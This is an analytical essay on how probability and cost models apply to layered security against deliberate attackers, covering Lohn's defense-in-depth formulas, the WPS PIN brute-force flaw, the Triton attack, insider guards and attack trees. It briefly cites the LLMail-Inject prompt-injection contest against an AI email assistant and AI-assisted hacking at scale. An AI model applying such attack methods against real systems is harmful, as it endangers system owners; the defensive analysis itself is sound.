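An analyst can model the attacker's choice as a decision and still use probabilities. An event tree contains only chance nodes, where the analyst gives each branch a probability and averages the results. A decision tree also has decision nodes, where the analyst works out which branch is best for the person choosing. In the mail example, treating the type of attack as a chance node gives a success rate of 0.72 percent, while treating it as a decision node gives 72 percent. To use a decision node, the analyst has to estimate the attacker's aims and knowledge. The probability of each choice is then "an output of analysis, not an input", in the words of the draft review.

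A game model also includes the defender's choice. For each possible defense, the analyst finds the attacker's best response, then selects the defense for which that response does the least damage. The householder would therefore choose some work on both routes, which has the lowest figure in the last column of the burglary table. SecurityInfoWatch's *Study findings provide new insights into terrorism* quotes Cox's 2008 article in support of such two-level models. Parnell and colleagues describe a version with a third level, in which the defender responds to the attack with resources bought earlier, such as a stock of medicine.

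These models still need an assumption about what the attacker knows. In another example from Brown and Cox, an attacker can carry out one of two plans and cares only about success. Both sides believe plan A has a 30 percent chance of working and plan B a 60 percent chance. A successful attack kills one million people if the target has no extra defenses. The defender can cut the death toll to 100,000 for one of the plans, or to 200,000 for both.

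Without more information, the attacker will choose B, so the defender should defend heavily against B. But suppose the attacker can find out in advance whether B will work. With probability 0.6 the answer is yes, and the attacker carries out B. With probability 0.4 the answer is no, and the attacker tries A, which succeeds 30 percent of the time. The chance of a successful A attack is then 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. If the defender protects only against B, the expected number of deaths is

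0.6 × 100,000 + 0.12 × 1,000,000 = 180,000

If the defender protects lightly against both plans, it is

(0.6 + 0.12) × 200,000 = 144,000

The attacker might also be able to investigate both plans. Brown and Cox assume that such an attacker carries out A if it will work, B if only B will work, and neither if both would fail. The same calculation then gives the last column:

| Defense | Expected deaths if the attacker can investigate neither plan | Only B | Both plans |
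|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy against A | 600,000 | 612,000 | 450,000 |
| Heavy against B | 60,000 | 180,000 | 342,000 |
| Light against both | 120,000 | 144,000 | 144,000 |

The defender may not know which column applies. Brown and Cox recommend robust optimization, which means choosing the defense whose worst result is least bad. Here that is the light defense against both plans, with at most 144,000 expected deaths. But if the attacker can investigate neither plan, this defense leads to twice as many expected deaths as the heavy defense against B.

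In Brown and Cox's own numbers, better information raises the chance of a successful attack from 60 percent to 72 percent, although they also suggest that it may make attackers less dangerous. They reason that an attacker who learns that both plans would fail will not attack. This does lower the chance of an attack from 100 percent to 72 percent, but every remaining attack succeeds.

Robust optimization also depends on which possibilities the defender considers. Every defense may look equally hopeless if the list includes attackers who know everything and can do anything, but a list that is too short may omit the real attacker. Ezell and von Winterfeldt reasonably asked that the alternatives be proven in published research and practical use, as they believed probabilistic risk assessment already had been. In its official response to the review, DHS promised to adopt all "credible, substantiated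 and actionable" recommendations in later assessments.

Where defenders have some evidence about who attacks them, they can combine probabilities with the worst case. Suppose that 95 percent of those who attack the mail system choose a type at random, and 5 percent know about the hundredth type and use it. The overall success rate is

0.95 × 0.0072 + 0.05 × 0.72 = 0.043

or about 4 percent. The informed 5 percent account for 84 percent of the successful attacks, so an error in estimating their share matters far more than an error in either filter's miss rate on the other 99 types.

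That share will not stay at 5 percent for long if knowledge of the weakness spreads. Littlewood and Strigini distinguish new kinds of intrusion from the repeated ones that may follow. Before anyone discovers a weakness, a defender can reasonably ask how long the first successful intrusion will take. Once someone has discovered it, intruders may exploit it intensively until the defender fixes it.

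## How feedback and retained progress turn multiplied odds into added effort

A miss rate describes one attempt, but an attacker who fails can often try again. Whether the next attempt is more likely to succeed depends on what the attacker learned from the failure and whether anything gained before it still works.

Suppose a safe has five layers of defense, each a dial with 100 settings, and opens only when all five dials are right. A thief who sets every dial at random has a 1 in 100 chance of getting any given dial right and a 1 in ten billion chance of getting all five right.

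### From a product to a sum

Three conditions could help the thief:

- Repeated attempts: the thief can try again after a failure.
- Feedback: the thief finds out which dials were wrong, for example because a dial clicks when it reaches the right setting.
- Retained progress: a setting that was right before a failed attempt is still right after it.

Repeated attempts alone do not improve the odds of any one attempt. The thief needs ten billion attempts on average, which would take more than 300 years at one per second. Keeping a list of failed combinations would only halve that time.

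Feedback does not help if the safe picks five new numbers after every failure. The thief hears which dials were right, but the information is already out of date. Retained progress does not help much without feedback either, because if the numbers stay the same and the dials are silent, the thief has no idea which ones to leave alone. (Physical progress is an exception, since a lock that a burglar has broken stays open whether or not the burglar knows it.)

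When all three conditions hold, the thief turns the first dial until it clicks, leaves it there and starts on the second. If the thief tries settings at random, each dial takes 100 tries on average, so the safe opens after about 500.

In general, suppose that each of n layers yields to an attempt with probability p1, p2 and so on up to pn. The average number of attempts is

1 / (p1 × p2 × … × pn) if the attacker must pass every layer afresh each time

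1/p1 + 1/p2 + … + 1/pn if the attacker can defeat them one by one and keep each gain

A sixth dial would raise the product from ten billion to a trillion, but the sum only from 500 to 600. The sum depends mostly on the hardest layer. If four layers yield to 1 attempt in 10 and a fifth to 1 in 1,000, the attacker needs about 1,040 attempts, and the fifth layer accounts for 1,000 of them.

The dials are statistically independent in both calculations. The thief simply no longer needs five pieces of luck at the same moment.

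Many attackers keep their gains only for a while. A stolen password, for example, works until its owner changes it. Suppose that the dials click, but the owner changes all five numbers on a schedule:

| When the owner changes the numbers | Average number of tries at a single dial before the safe opens |
|---|---|
| Never | 500 |
| After every 100 tries | About 29,000 |
| After every 10 tries | About 410 million |
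| After every wrong try | About 10 billion |

Changing the numbers after every 100 tries makes the thief's job almost 60 times as long, while adding a sixth dial would make it only a fifth longer.

In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Herbert Simon (1962) used a safe whose dials click at the correct setting to explain how people solve hard problems. The safe has ten dials with 100 settings each. A thief who tries each dial's settings in order needs an average of 50 tries per dial, or 500 in total. Without the clicks, the thief would have to search about fifty billion billion combinations.

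Simon also told a story about two watchmakers that isolates the effect of retained progress. Both make watches of 1,000 parts, and both can see how far they have got. Whenever the phone rings, Tempus puts down his unfinished watch and it falls to pieces. Hora builds stable groups of ten parts, then joins ten groups into a larger one, so he loses only the group he is working on. Simon estimated that if the phone rings once for every hundred parts, Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch as Hora. Simon's shortcut counts only the parts that each man loses, and a full calculation gives about 2,000.

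Like Hora, an attacker can benefit from keeping only some progress. Suppose the thief can secure progress only once, after getting the first three dials right together, and must then get the last two right together. The average number of attempts falls from ten billion to 1,000,000 + 10,000, or about a million.

### The Wi-Fi Protected Setup flaw

The designers of Wi-Fi Protected Setup created a stopping point of this kind by mistake. The Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry association, introduced this popular feature in 2007 so that people wouldn't have to configure a wireless network by hand. In one version, the user reads an eight-digit PIN from a label on the router and types it into a computer. Anyone within range who has the PIN can obtain the network's password.

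A Wi-Fi Protected Setup PIN has eight digits, but the last is a checksum of the other seven, so only ten million PINs are valid. Viehböck (2011), in *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup*, found that an attacker has to try at most 11,000 of them.

The computer and the router check the PIN in two halves. If the first four digits are wrong, the router sends an error message immediately. If they are right, the exchange continues, and an error comes later only if the second half is wrong. The attacker can therefore find the first half in at most 10,000 tries and then the three unknown digits of the second half in at most 1,000:

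10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000

The CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011), a public warning from the same week, gives the same total. It starts from 100 million because it includes the effect of the checksum, which reduces the count to ten million. Checking the halves separately reduces it from ten million to 11,000.

All three conditions were present. Many routers allowed unlimited attempts, the timing of the error message revealed which half of the PIN was wrong, and the PIN stayed the same, so a correct first half remained correct. At 1.3 seconds per attempt, 11,000 tries take just under four hours. If the routers had checked the whole PIN at once, trying all ten million combinations would have taken about five months.

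Lock-outs slow the attack without removing the attacker's progress. Viehböck calculated that a one-hour pause after every five failures would stretch the attack to at most 92 days, and he noted that routers typically run for several months. If the router did not check the first half of the PIN separately, the search could take more than 200 years with the same pauses. Technicolor, one of the manufacturers, told the CERT Coordination Center that it would instead lock its routers after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset them.

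### Blockade and delay

Andrew Lohn has written formulas for how many layers a defender needs against many attackers. *Defense in Depth* (Lohn, 2019) distinguishes two strategies. In a blockade, the defender installs enough layers that no attacker is likely to get past all of them. In a delay strategy, the defender expects every layer to fall eventually and uses the delay to find the intruder.

The formula for a blockade is

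L = 1 − (1 − p^n)^N

- p is the miss rate, which Lohn assumes is the same for every layer.
- n is the number of layers.
- N is the number of attempts.
- L is the probability that at least one attempt succeeds.

If the n layers are independent, one attempt gets past all of them with probability p^n, so it fails with probability 1 − p^n. If the attempts are also independent, all N attempts fail with probability (1 − p^n)^N. A million random attempts on the five-dial safe would have about a 1 in 10,000 chance of opening it.

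N has to count only distinct attempts. A worm that uses the same trick on the same network a million times has, in effect, made one attempt. Lohn returned to the subject in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) because he expected that AI might let attackers make huge numbers of distinct attempts.

He found the result encouraging for defenders. Ten layers that each fail 43 percent of the time have about a 99.9 percent chance of withstanding five attempts. The same protection against five million attempts takes 17 more layers, because the number of layers needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of attempts.

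For a delay strategy, the probability that one intruder gets through all the layers unnoticed is

e^(−λτn)

where λ is the rate at which the defender discovers intruders and τ is the time an intruder needs to break one layer. If discovery takes as long, on average, as breaking one layer, then λτ = 1. An intruder gets past 20 layers with a probability of about 2 in a billion, and a million intruders have a 0.2 percent chance that at least one succeeds. Making both sides faster by the same factor does not change λτ, though it lets attackers fit more attempts into a year.

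In this version intruders cover their tracks, and each has to break every layer personally. The 2019 paper also contains a version in which all attackers break the same pool of layers while the defender finds and repairs them. There the defender needs

n > N × (time to find and repair a broken layer) / (time to break one)

where N is now the number of attackers. If repairs take ten days and breaking a layer takes two, one attacker requires more than five layers and a hundred attackers require more than 500. Lohn compared this to the game of whack-a-mole and called it untenable for organizations that face many threats. The difference between the two results comes from who benefits when a layer breaks. If each attacker's progress also helps the others, the required number of layers grows in proportion to the number of attackers instead of with its logarithm.

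### Attackers that learn

Lohn's 2025 paper adds attackers who keep their gains. Once such an attacker has defeated a layer, it stays open to that attacker until the defender notices. The average number of failed attempts before all n layers are open is

F = n(1 − p) / p

This formula leaves out successful attempts. For the five-dial safe it gives 495, and the five successful attempts bring the total to 500.

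Every attempt also exposes the attacker. If the defender notices each one with probability d, the chance of going unnoticed is u = 1 − d per attempt. With A separate attackers, Lohn calculates the probability of at least one breach as

L = 1 − (1 − u^F)^A

In his main example, 100,000 attackers face 15 layers. Each layer yields to 1 attempt in 20, and the defender notices 5 percent of attempts:

1. F = 15 × 0.95 / 0.05 = 285 failed attempts.
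2. One attacker stays unnoticed through all of them with probability 0.95^285, or about 4.5 in ten million.
3. At least one of the 100,000 attackers succeeds with probability 4.4 percent.

This agrees with Lohn's statement that the risk is below 5 percent. If the defender can also notice the 15 winning attempts, the exponent becomes 300 and the risk falls to 2.1 percent.

But the calculation is seriously wrong because it assumes every attacker has average luck. Suppose one attacker fails 38 times at a layer and another gets through on the first try. They average 19 failures, and an attacker with exactly 19 would stay unnoticed 38 percent of the time. But the first attacker stays unnoticed 14 percent of the time and the second always does, so their average is 57 percent. Among 100,000 attackers, the lucky few have the most effect on how many stay unnoticed.

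Averaging over all possible numbers of failures gives the chance of passing one layer unnoticed as

p / (1 − (1 − p)u) = 0.05 / (1 − 0.95 × 0.95) = 0.51

Raising this probability to the fifteenth power gives about 4.5 in 100,000, which is 100 times Lohn's figure. With 100,000 attackers, a breach is about 99 percent likely, or 87 percent if the defender can also notice the winning attempts. The defender needs 22 layers instead of 15 to bring the risk below 5 percent.

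Real attackers may vary even more than the corrected formula assumes. *LLMail-Inject* (2025) describes a contest to sneak malicious instructions past defenses around an AI email assistant. It reports that successful teams averaged 89 to 506 submissions before their first success, depending on the defense, with standard deviations about two to five times those averages.

The correction also changes the advice for defenders. Lohn summarizes his model with the condition

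nd/p − ln(A) > 1

in which doubling the number of layers, the detection rate or the difficulty of each layer has the same effect. Any of the three, he calculates, would cut the risk in his example to roughly one in a hundred million. In the corrected version, doubling the number of layers cuts it to 0.02 percent, while doubling either of the others cuts it only to about 1 percent.

Lohn's broader conclusion still holds after the correction. In the example, each extra layer roughly halves an attacker's chance of success, so the defender can offset twice as many attackers by adding about one layer. Lohn's 2026 version of the paper has the same formulas, example and conclusion.

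That conclusion depends on two of Lohn's assumptions. The first is that a defender who notices an attacker then finds and repairs every broken layer, for example by changing passwords and patching software. The second is that attackers do not share what they learn, because defenders might be listening. Without these assumptions, each new attacker can continue where the last one was caught, and attackers break all 15 layers after about 300 attempts in total. Since the defender notices each attacker after 20 attempts on average, about 15 of the 100,000 attackers would be enough if they worked in relay.

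Attackers who cooperate closely, or one attacker with many accounts, could work this way. But a patch made in response to one attacker also blocks others who rely on the same flaw, which favors the defender, and Lohn leaves this out. Neither of his papers estimates how often repairs are complete or how much attackers share.

Lohn has also been more pessimistic in public. In a December 2025 opinion article about AI-assisted hacking, he warned that defense in depth was breaking down against adaptive attackers operating at large scale, according to a summary from his research center at Georgetown, CSET's *Anthropic's AI Attack Threatens the Strategy at the Foundation of Cybersecurity* (2025).

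### A route past every layer

Even with perfect repairs and no sharing, Lohn's 2025 models assume that the layers are independent. Suppose instead that one attempt in a million finds a route past every layer at once, perhaps because the same administrator account controls them all. If s is the probability of finding this route, the chance that an attempt succeeds is

s + (1 − s) × p^n

Adding layers shrinks the second term but not the first. Over a million independent attempts, the attacker finds the shared route at least once with probability

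1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 = 0.63

For layers that each yield to 1 attempt in 100, the results are:

| Layers | Chance of a breach in a million attempts if the layers are independent | Chance of a breach if there is also a shared route |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 63% | 86% |
| 4 | 1% | 64% |
| 5 | 0.01% | 63% |
| 10 | 1 in 100 trillion | 63% |

Shared maintenance mistakes created the same kind of floor at the fuel depot. But the depot's gauge sticks only once in ten years, so a one-in-a-million weakness would hardly ever matter there. An attacker who can automate attempts might make a million in a day.

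Lohn's 2019 paper allows for dependence between layers, but not of this kind. It multiplies p^n by f^(n − 1), where f is how many times more likely a layer is to fail when the others have failed. For the two intrusion detectors that struggled in heavy traffic, f is 50, and each further detector of the same kind still halves the joint miss rate. Whenever f × p is below one, enough layers would bring the joint failure rate as close to zero as the defender likes. So no constant f that meets this condition can represent a route that stays open however many layers the defender adds.

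The shared route also undermines the corrected version of Lohn's example. With 22 layers, 100,000 attackers who learn have less than a 5 percent chance of a breach. But together they make about two million attempts before the defender has noticed them all. If one attempt in a million finds a shared route, the chance of a breach rises to about 85 percent.

To keep the risk below 5 percent, the defender would have to allow fewer than about 51,000 attempts or, if still allowing a million, make the route rarer than about one attempt in 20 million.

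## Attacks on what the layers share

An attacker can often bypass every layer because the layers depend on the same thing. Suppose the householder gives a neighbor the front-door key, the alarm code and the combination of the safe. The lock, alarm and safe work as well as before, but a burglar who bribes the neighbor can bypass all three.

Accidents can also disable several layers through something they share. In *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004), Don Norman, a specialist in design and human error, gives the example of a DC-10 airliner whose three hydraulic lines ran through one part of the fuselage. An accident that destroyed that part disabled all three. Engineers can use records of such accidents to estimate the beta factor, but the records are a poor guide to attacks, because attackers deliberately look for the shared part.

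An attacker can also choose when failures happen. At the fuel depot, a mistake by the maintenance crew leads to an overflow only if the gauge happens to stick before somebody corrects the mistake. A saboteur on the crew could disable all three layers and then jam the gauge.

The shared part may be outside the organization. According to the security company Claroty, customers of several industrial suppliers installed the malicious program Havex when they downloaded legitimate software updates, which gave the attackers a way into their control systems. A contractor's employee can also have access to many sites. Bunn and Sagan's *A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* describes a man who worked at five American nuclear plants between 2002 and 2008 and had unescorted access outside the most sensitive areas. Police in Yemen later arrested him for alleged involvement in al-Qaeda.

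### The Triton attack

A petrochemical plant has a control system, which operators use to run the plant, and a safety system, which shuts it down if conditions become dangerous. The safety system is meant to work when the control system fails, so an analyst would normally count it as an independent layer.

In 2017 attackers got into both systems at a plant in the Middle East. According to an FBI notice, they used malware called Triton against the plant's safety controllers in June and again in August. The US government attributes the malware to a Russian state research institute.

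A network connected the layers. Dark Reading's *Triton Malware Still Targeting Energy Firms* reports that the attackers moved through the office and plant networks to reach the safety system. Tripwire's *New Triton Attack Framework Targeting ICS Systems* adds that the attackers already had access to the control system and could have shut the plant down from there, but went on to the safety controllers.

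FireEye, the security firm that investigated, found that the attackers had gained remote access to an engineering workstation, a computer used to program the safety controllers. CircleID's *Triton Cyberattack Causes Disruption to Critical Infrastructure* (2017) quotes FireEye's finding that they used Triton from that workstation to reprogram the controllers. Cisco's *How Does Triton Attack Triconex Industrial Safety Systems* explains that this model also has a physical barrier, because it accepts a new program only when somebody has turned a key on the controller to "PROGRAM". The key was presumably already in that position when the attackers gained access.

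Then some of the controllers went into a failed safe state, which automatically shut down the plant and led its owner to investigate. Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* links the shutdown to application code in the controllers' redundant units, and the Center for Threat-Informed Defense attributes it to a fault in the malware. Nozomi Networks' *New TRITON ICS Malware Is Bold and Important* reports that FireEye believed with moderate confidence that the attackers had caused the shutdown by accident while developing the ability to do physical damage. The plant suffered no such damage, but it stayed shut for several days, according to an advisory from CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

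Suppose an analyst estimates that the control system will let conditions become dangerous once in ten years, and that the safety system will fail to respond 1 time in 1,000. Multiplying these gives one accident in 10,000 years. Neither estimate applies to an attacker who controls both systems, because the attacker can disable the safety system and then create the dangerous conditions. The two failures are then completely dependent, even though they may be nearly independent when the cause is a stuck valve.

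The shutdown seems to have resulted from the attackers' own mistake, so it is weak evidence that the safety layer could resist such an attack. One incident also cannot show how often attackers succeed in crossing from one system to the other. In 2019, *TRITON Actor TTP Profile*, by Miller, Brubaker and colleagues, confirmed that the same attackers had broken into a second facility.

### When more guards add risk

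After the attacks of September 11, 2001, many American experts called for more guards at nuclear sites. Scott Sagan, a political scientist at Stanford, warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that adding guards could make the sites less secure. He gave three reasons: a new guard might be an insider who helps the attackers, guards might work less hard when there are more of them, and managers might take more risks because they feel safer.

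Sagan introduced the insider problem with aircraft engines, in a passage that Farnam Street's *An Introduction to the Mental Model of Redundancy (with examples)* reproduces. An extra engine can keep a plane in the air if the others fail, but it can also catch fire and destroy them. He assumed that 40 percent of engine failures would disable all the other engines. If each engine fails on 1 flight in 1,000 and a plane can fly on one engine, the number of crashes per 10,000 flights is about:

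- 10 with one engine
- 8 with two engines
- 12 with three engines
- 16 with four engines

The second engine helps, but after that each extra engine adds more risk of fire than it removes risk of losing all power.

A guard who works for the attackers resembles the burning engine. If a fraction q of guards are insiders, and they become insiders independently of each other, the chance of at least one among n guards is

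1 − (1 − q)^n

The table uses a rate of 1 in 100, which is only an illustration:

| Guards | Chance of at least one insider | Chance of at least two |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 0.1% |
| 20 | 18.2% | 1.7% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 8.9% |
| 100 | 63.4% | 26.4% |

The rate may also rise as the force grows, because a site that hires quickly may check backgrounds less carefully. Bunn (2004) made this point in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, which replied to Sagan but here added to his case. If a site expands from 5 guards to 20 and the rate among the 15 recruits is 2 in 100, the chance of at least one insider rises to about 30 percent.

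Guards sometimes turn against the people and places they protect. When India's prime minister Indira Gandhi received death threats in 1984, officials posted extra security staff at her home. Two of her guards, one of them recently added, killed her that October. Bunn and Sagan also cite a database in which guards committed 41 percent of the insider thefts at guarded non-nuclear sites.

But an attack can fail even with an insider's help. Bunn pointed out that one turncoat could be disastrous if five guards faced three attackers, but should hardly matter if there were 20 guards. A larger force can also require two people to be present wherever one insider could cause a catastrophe. In the table, 20 guards who always work in pairs are safer in this respect than five who work alone. An attack would need two insiders among the 20, which has a 1.7 percent chance, but only one among the five, which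 has a 4.9 percent chance.

The two-person rule assumes that the two people will not both help the attacker. Gandhi's killers violated that assumption by conspiring. At Northern Bank in Northern Ireland, two managers had to work together to open the vault, so in 2004 thieves kidnapped both managers' families and forced the managers to help steal £26 million. A background check would not have identified either manager as a risk, because the thieves created the common cause of failure themselves.

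Sagan's second reason, shirking, happens when people do less because they expect others to do the work. Bunn describes Sagan's model, in which a single guard is 75 percent effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn replaced the subtraction with multiplication, so that each additional guard leaves the others at 85 percent, or at 95 percent, of their previous effectiveness. The chance that at least one guard does the job is then:

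| Guards | Subtract 15 points | Multiply by 0.85 | Multiply by 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn found multiplication more plausible, since many sites employ large guard forces and their managers evidently believe that six guards are of some use. He also suggested that guards might be more effective in a larger force, because guards who expect to lose a fight may run away. He noted that nobody had public data on the size of any of these effects, and proposed getting some from exercises in which mock attackers try to break into real sites.

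All these curves treat the guards' failures as independent. Shirking in this model raises each guard's miss rate, so an engineer who remeasured the rates after hiring could still multiply them. An insider can break that independence, because one person's betrayal can make the other guards fail.

Sagan's example of the third reason, overcompensation, is the space shuttle Challenger. Each booster joint had two rubber O-ring seals. On the night before the 1986 launch, engineers warned that cold might affect the first seal, and managers at the manufacturer initially wanted to postpone. They changed their minds after a NASA official reminded them of the backup. The cold impaired both seals. On Sagan's account, the managers wrongly treated the second seal as independent of the first. Other scholars explain the decision by pressure to launch or by NASA's rules for accepting risk.

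Yellman (2006), in *Redundancy in Designs*, objected that Sagan had overemphasized the pitfalls of redundancy. Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, tested the three mechanisms in a computer simulation. Insiders made security fall as the guard force grew, and shirking made the decline worse. Overcompensation alone did not reverse the benefit of hiring more guards, though it left the site more exposed to insiders. The first result depends heavily on the assumption that the site's capacity to supervise guards stays constant as their number rises. A site that hired supervisors along with guards might avoid the decline.

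Sagan's argument is therefore good evidence that more guards can reduce security, but not that they usually do. He and Bunn later agreed that managers should not assume that adding guards automatically increases security.

### Three channels and two kinds of attack

Redundancy can also protect against one of an attacker's aims while helping the attacker achieve another. *Diversity, Safety and Security in Embedded Systems* (Gashi, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2016) examines a machine whose controller exchanges encrypted messages with an electric motor over three separate cables. At each end, a component called a voter compares the three messages and accepts the majority version. If one channel fails by accident, the other two keep the machine running.

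An attacker who wants to forge commands has to break the encryption on two of the three channels, because the voter would reject a single false message. An attacker who wants to read secret information can break any one of them, so the channels work as layers against forgery but not against eavesdropping.

Gashi and colleagues first considered an attacker who has recorded some messages and searches for the encryption keys. The designers could use the same key on all three channels or a different one on each. Suppose that a flaw has reduced the number of possible keys to T, and that the attacker can afford to try t of them, where t is less than T. Writing τ for t/T, the chances of success are:

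| | Read secrets | Forge commands |
|---|---|---|
| Same key on all channels | τ | τ |
| Different keys | τ | about τ²/2 |

Giving each channel its own key does not make secrets easier to read, because the attacker's best strategy is still to keep trying keys on one channel, where each wrong guess leaves fewer possibilities than on the untried channels. But it does make forgery much harder. An attacker who can try 20 percent of the possible keys has a 20 percent chance of forging commands if the channels share a key, and about a 2 percent chance if each has its own.

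Multiplying 20 percent by 20 percent would give 4 percent, which is too high. That figure would be right only if the attacker could make the full number of tries on both channels, but every try on the first leaves one fewer for the second. An attacker with a fixed number of tries can therefore have a lower chance of success than the product of the separate chances.

The advantage of different keys shrinks as the attacker's resources grow. An attacker needs about three times as many tries to have a 20 percent chance of forging commands, but only twice as many to be certain of success. The average number of tries also only doubles, because each key stays useful once the attacker has found it. Gashi and colleagues conclude that different keys greatly strengthen encryption that is already fairly strong but do little for weak encryption. They assume that finding one key reveals nothing about the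 next.

Different keys may not help if the encryption product itself has a serious flaw that the attacker knows about and the designers do not. The designers could then buy products from different suppliers. Gashi and colleagues assume that the products look equally good, so the designers choose among them at random:

| Products used in the three channels | Read secrets if 1 of 5 products has a flaw | Forge commands if 1 of 5 has a flaw | Read secrets if 3 of 7 have a flaw | Forge commands if 3 of 7 have a flaw |
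|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% | 43% | 43% |
| Two | 40% | 20% | 71% | 43% |
| Three | 60% | 0% | 89% | 37% |

Buying a second product makes secrets easier to steal without making commands harder to forge, because one of the two products still controls a majority of the channels. A third product makes forgery harder, but it also makes secrets even easier to steal. If one product in five has a flaw, using three products instead of one is worthwhile only when forged commands cost more than twice as much as stolen secrets. If three in seven have a flaw, forged commands must cost more than eight times as much. If half or more have a flaw, using three is never worthwhile.

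Gashi and colleagues expect that three products will usually be the better choice for machines that a sophisticated attacker would want to sabotage, because forged commands can cause expensive accidents. The products still have to differ enough to avoid sharing weaknesses. For example, two suppliers might use the same faulty method of generating keys. Gashi and colleagues also suggest that a buyer might use different couriers and warehouses for each channel's chips, in case an attacker temporarily takes some on the way to the factory.

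## Fault trees and attack trees

An analyst can draw every known way past a set of layers as one diagram, which makes weak routes and shared parts easier to spot. Safety engineers use fault trees for this, and security engineers use attack trees. The diagrams have the same shape, but engineers usually put probabilities on fault trees and often put costs on attack trees, which can lead to quite different choices about where to add a layer.

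A fault tree has an unwanted event at the top, such as petrol running over the top of a tank. The analyst works downward, asking what could cause that event and what could cause each of the causes, and stops at basic events such as a stuck gauge. An attack tree has an attacker's goal at the top and single steps, such as picking a lock, at the bottom. Two kinds of gate connect the levels:

- AND gate: the event above happens only if every event below it happens.
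- OR gate: any one of the events below is enough.

Layers that must all fail go under an AND gate, and alternative routes go under an OR gate. Suppose a thief wants to get into a facility's storeroom:

- Thief enters the storeroom (OR)
  - Route one (AND)
    - Thief defeats the lock
    - Thief defeats the alarm
  - Route two: thief bribes the guard

A minimal cut set is a combination of bottom events that causes the top event, but would not if any one of them were removed. The storeroom has two, {lock, alarm} and {guard}. A thief who picks the lock and bribes the guard also gets in, but did not need to pick the lock, so {lock, guard} is not minimal. A cut set with one member deserves attention first, because no other layer backs it up.

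### Origins

According to Ericson (1999), H. Watson and A. Mearns of Bell Labs developed fault tree analysis around 1961 to evaluate the launch control system of the Minuteman nuclear missile. Boeing, which dates the technique to 1962, then applied it to the missile program.

NASA was slower to accept numerical risk analysis. According to *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), an estimate early in the Apollo project of the chance that astronauts would reach the moon and return safely was so low that it discouraged NASA from such calculations until after the Challenger accident in 1986. The nuclear industry took up probabilistic risk assessment after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission then published the standard manual, *Fault Tree Handbook* (Vesely, Goldberg and colleagues, 1981).

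Attack trees grew out of fault trees. *Attack Trees vs. Fault Trees* (Budde, Kolb and Stoelinga, 2021) traces attack trees to the "threat logic trees" that Weiss introduced in 1991. The cryptographer Bruce Schneier filed a patent application on attack trees in 1996, and most people credit him with the idea because of his magazine article *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999).

Schneier explained attack trees by example, and Mauw and Oostdijk (2005) gave them a formal basis in *Foundations of Attack Trees*. They define an attack as a collection of steps, and the meaning of a tree as the set of attacks it describes. Two analysts may draw different trees for the same set of attacks, and a sound calculation should give the same answer for both trees.

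### One facility, two calculations

Suppose the analyst has these figures for the storeroom:

| | Probability of failure | Cost to the thief |
|---|---|---|
| Lock | 0.01 | $10,000 |
| Alarm | 0.02 | $20,000 |
| Guard | 0.001 | $15,000 |

In a fault tree with independent events, an AND gate multiplies probabilities. An OR gate adds them and subtracts the chance that both events happen, which the sum has counted twice:

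- Route one fails with probability 0.01 × 0.02 = 0.0002.
- The facility fails with probability 0.0002 + 0.001 − (0.0002 × 0.001), or about 0.0012.

Schneier's rules for costs are different. An AND gate adds, because the thief has to pay for every step. An OR gate takes the minimum, because the thief can choose the cheapest alternative:

- Route one costs $10,000 + $20,000 = $30,000.
- The cheapest attack on the facility costs $15,000, because the guard is cheaper than route one.

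Now suppose the owner adds an inner door to route one. The door fails with probability 0.01 and costs $25,000 to defeat.

| | Without the inner door | With the inner door |
|---|---|---|
| Failure probability of route one | 0.0002 | 0.000002 |
| Failure probability of the facility | 0.0012 | 0.0010 |
| Cost of route one | $30,000 | $55,000 |
| Cost of the cheapest attack | $15,000 | $15,000 |

An engineer who looks only at route one sees a hundredfold improvement. The cheapest attack is unchanged, however, and the complete fault tree shows total risk falling by only about 16 percent, because most of the remaining risk comes from the guard.

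A complete fault tree would therefore have pointed to the guard too. But its figure of 0.001 for him is an average over a mix of cases, and the probability is close to 1 whenever a thief offers him a large enough bribe. The cost tree avoids this error because it assumes that somebody is trying to get in and shows only how much that would cost.

Schneier found the same pattern in PGP, a program for encrypting email. Users worried about whether to use 1,024-bit or 2,048-bit encryption keys. But recording a victim's keystrokes or tampering with the program on the victim's computer was much easier than breaking even the shorter key. Doubling the key length, like adding the inner door, strengthened a route that was already difficult to attack.

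### Why the OR gates differ

Budde and colleagues show that basic fault trees and attack trees are mathematically equivalent until analysts assign numbers to them. Both have the same gates and the same minimal cut sets. They then differ because safety and security analysts want to calculate different things, even when both use probabilities.

In a fault tree, an OR gate gives the chance that at least one of the events happens, since any component may fail at any time. In an attack tree, it usually gives the probability of the most promising alternative, since the attacker is likely to pick that one and not try everything. In one of their examples the same tree gives 0.455 by the fault tree rule and 0.35 by the attack tree rule. These results would follow, for instance, if an OR gate joined events with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.3, and an AND gate joined the result to an event with a probability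 of 0.7:

- Fault tree: (0.5 + 0.3 − 0.15) × 0.7 = 0.455
- Attack tree: 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35

The attack tree rule suits an attacker who gets one try. If the attacker can try the second alternative after the first fails, the rule underestimates the chance of success, and the fault tree rule is more accurate. An attacker's presence also changes the probabilities at the bottom of the tree, so the attack tree rule's lower number doesn't mean that attacks are less dangerous than accidents.

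### Other attributes

Analysts can calculate several other attributes in the same way, from the bottom of the tree to the top:

| Attribute | AND gate | OR gate |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the cheapest attack | Add | Take the lowest |
| Shortest time for one attacker | Add | Take the lowest |
| Shortest time if accomplices do all the steps at once | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
| Least skill required | Take the highest | Take the lowest |
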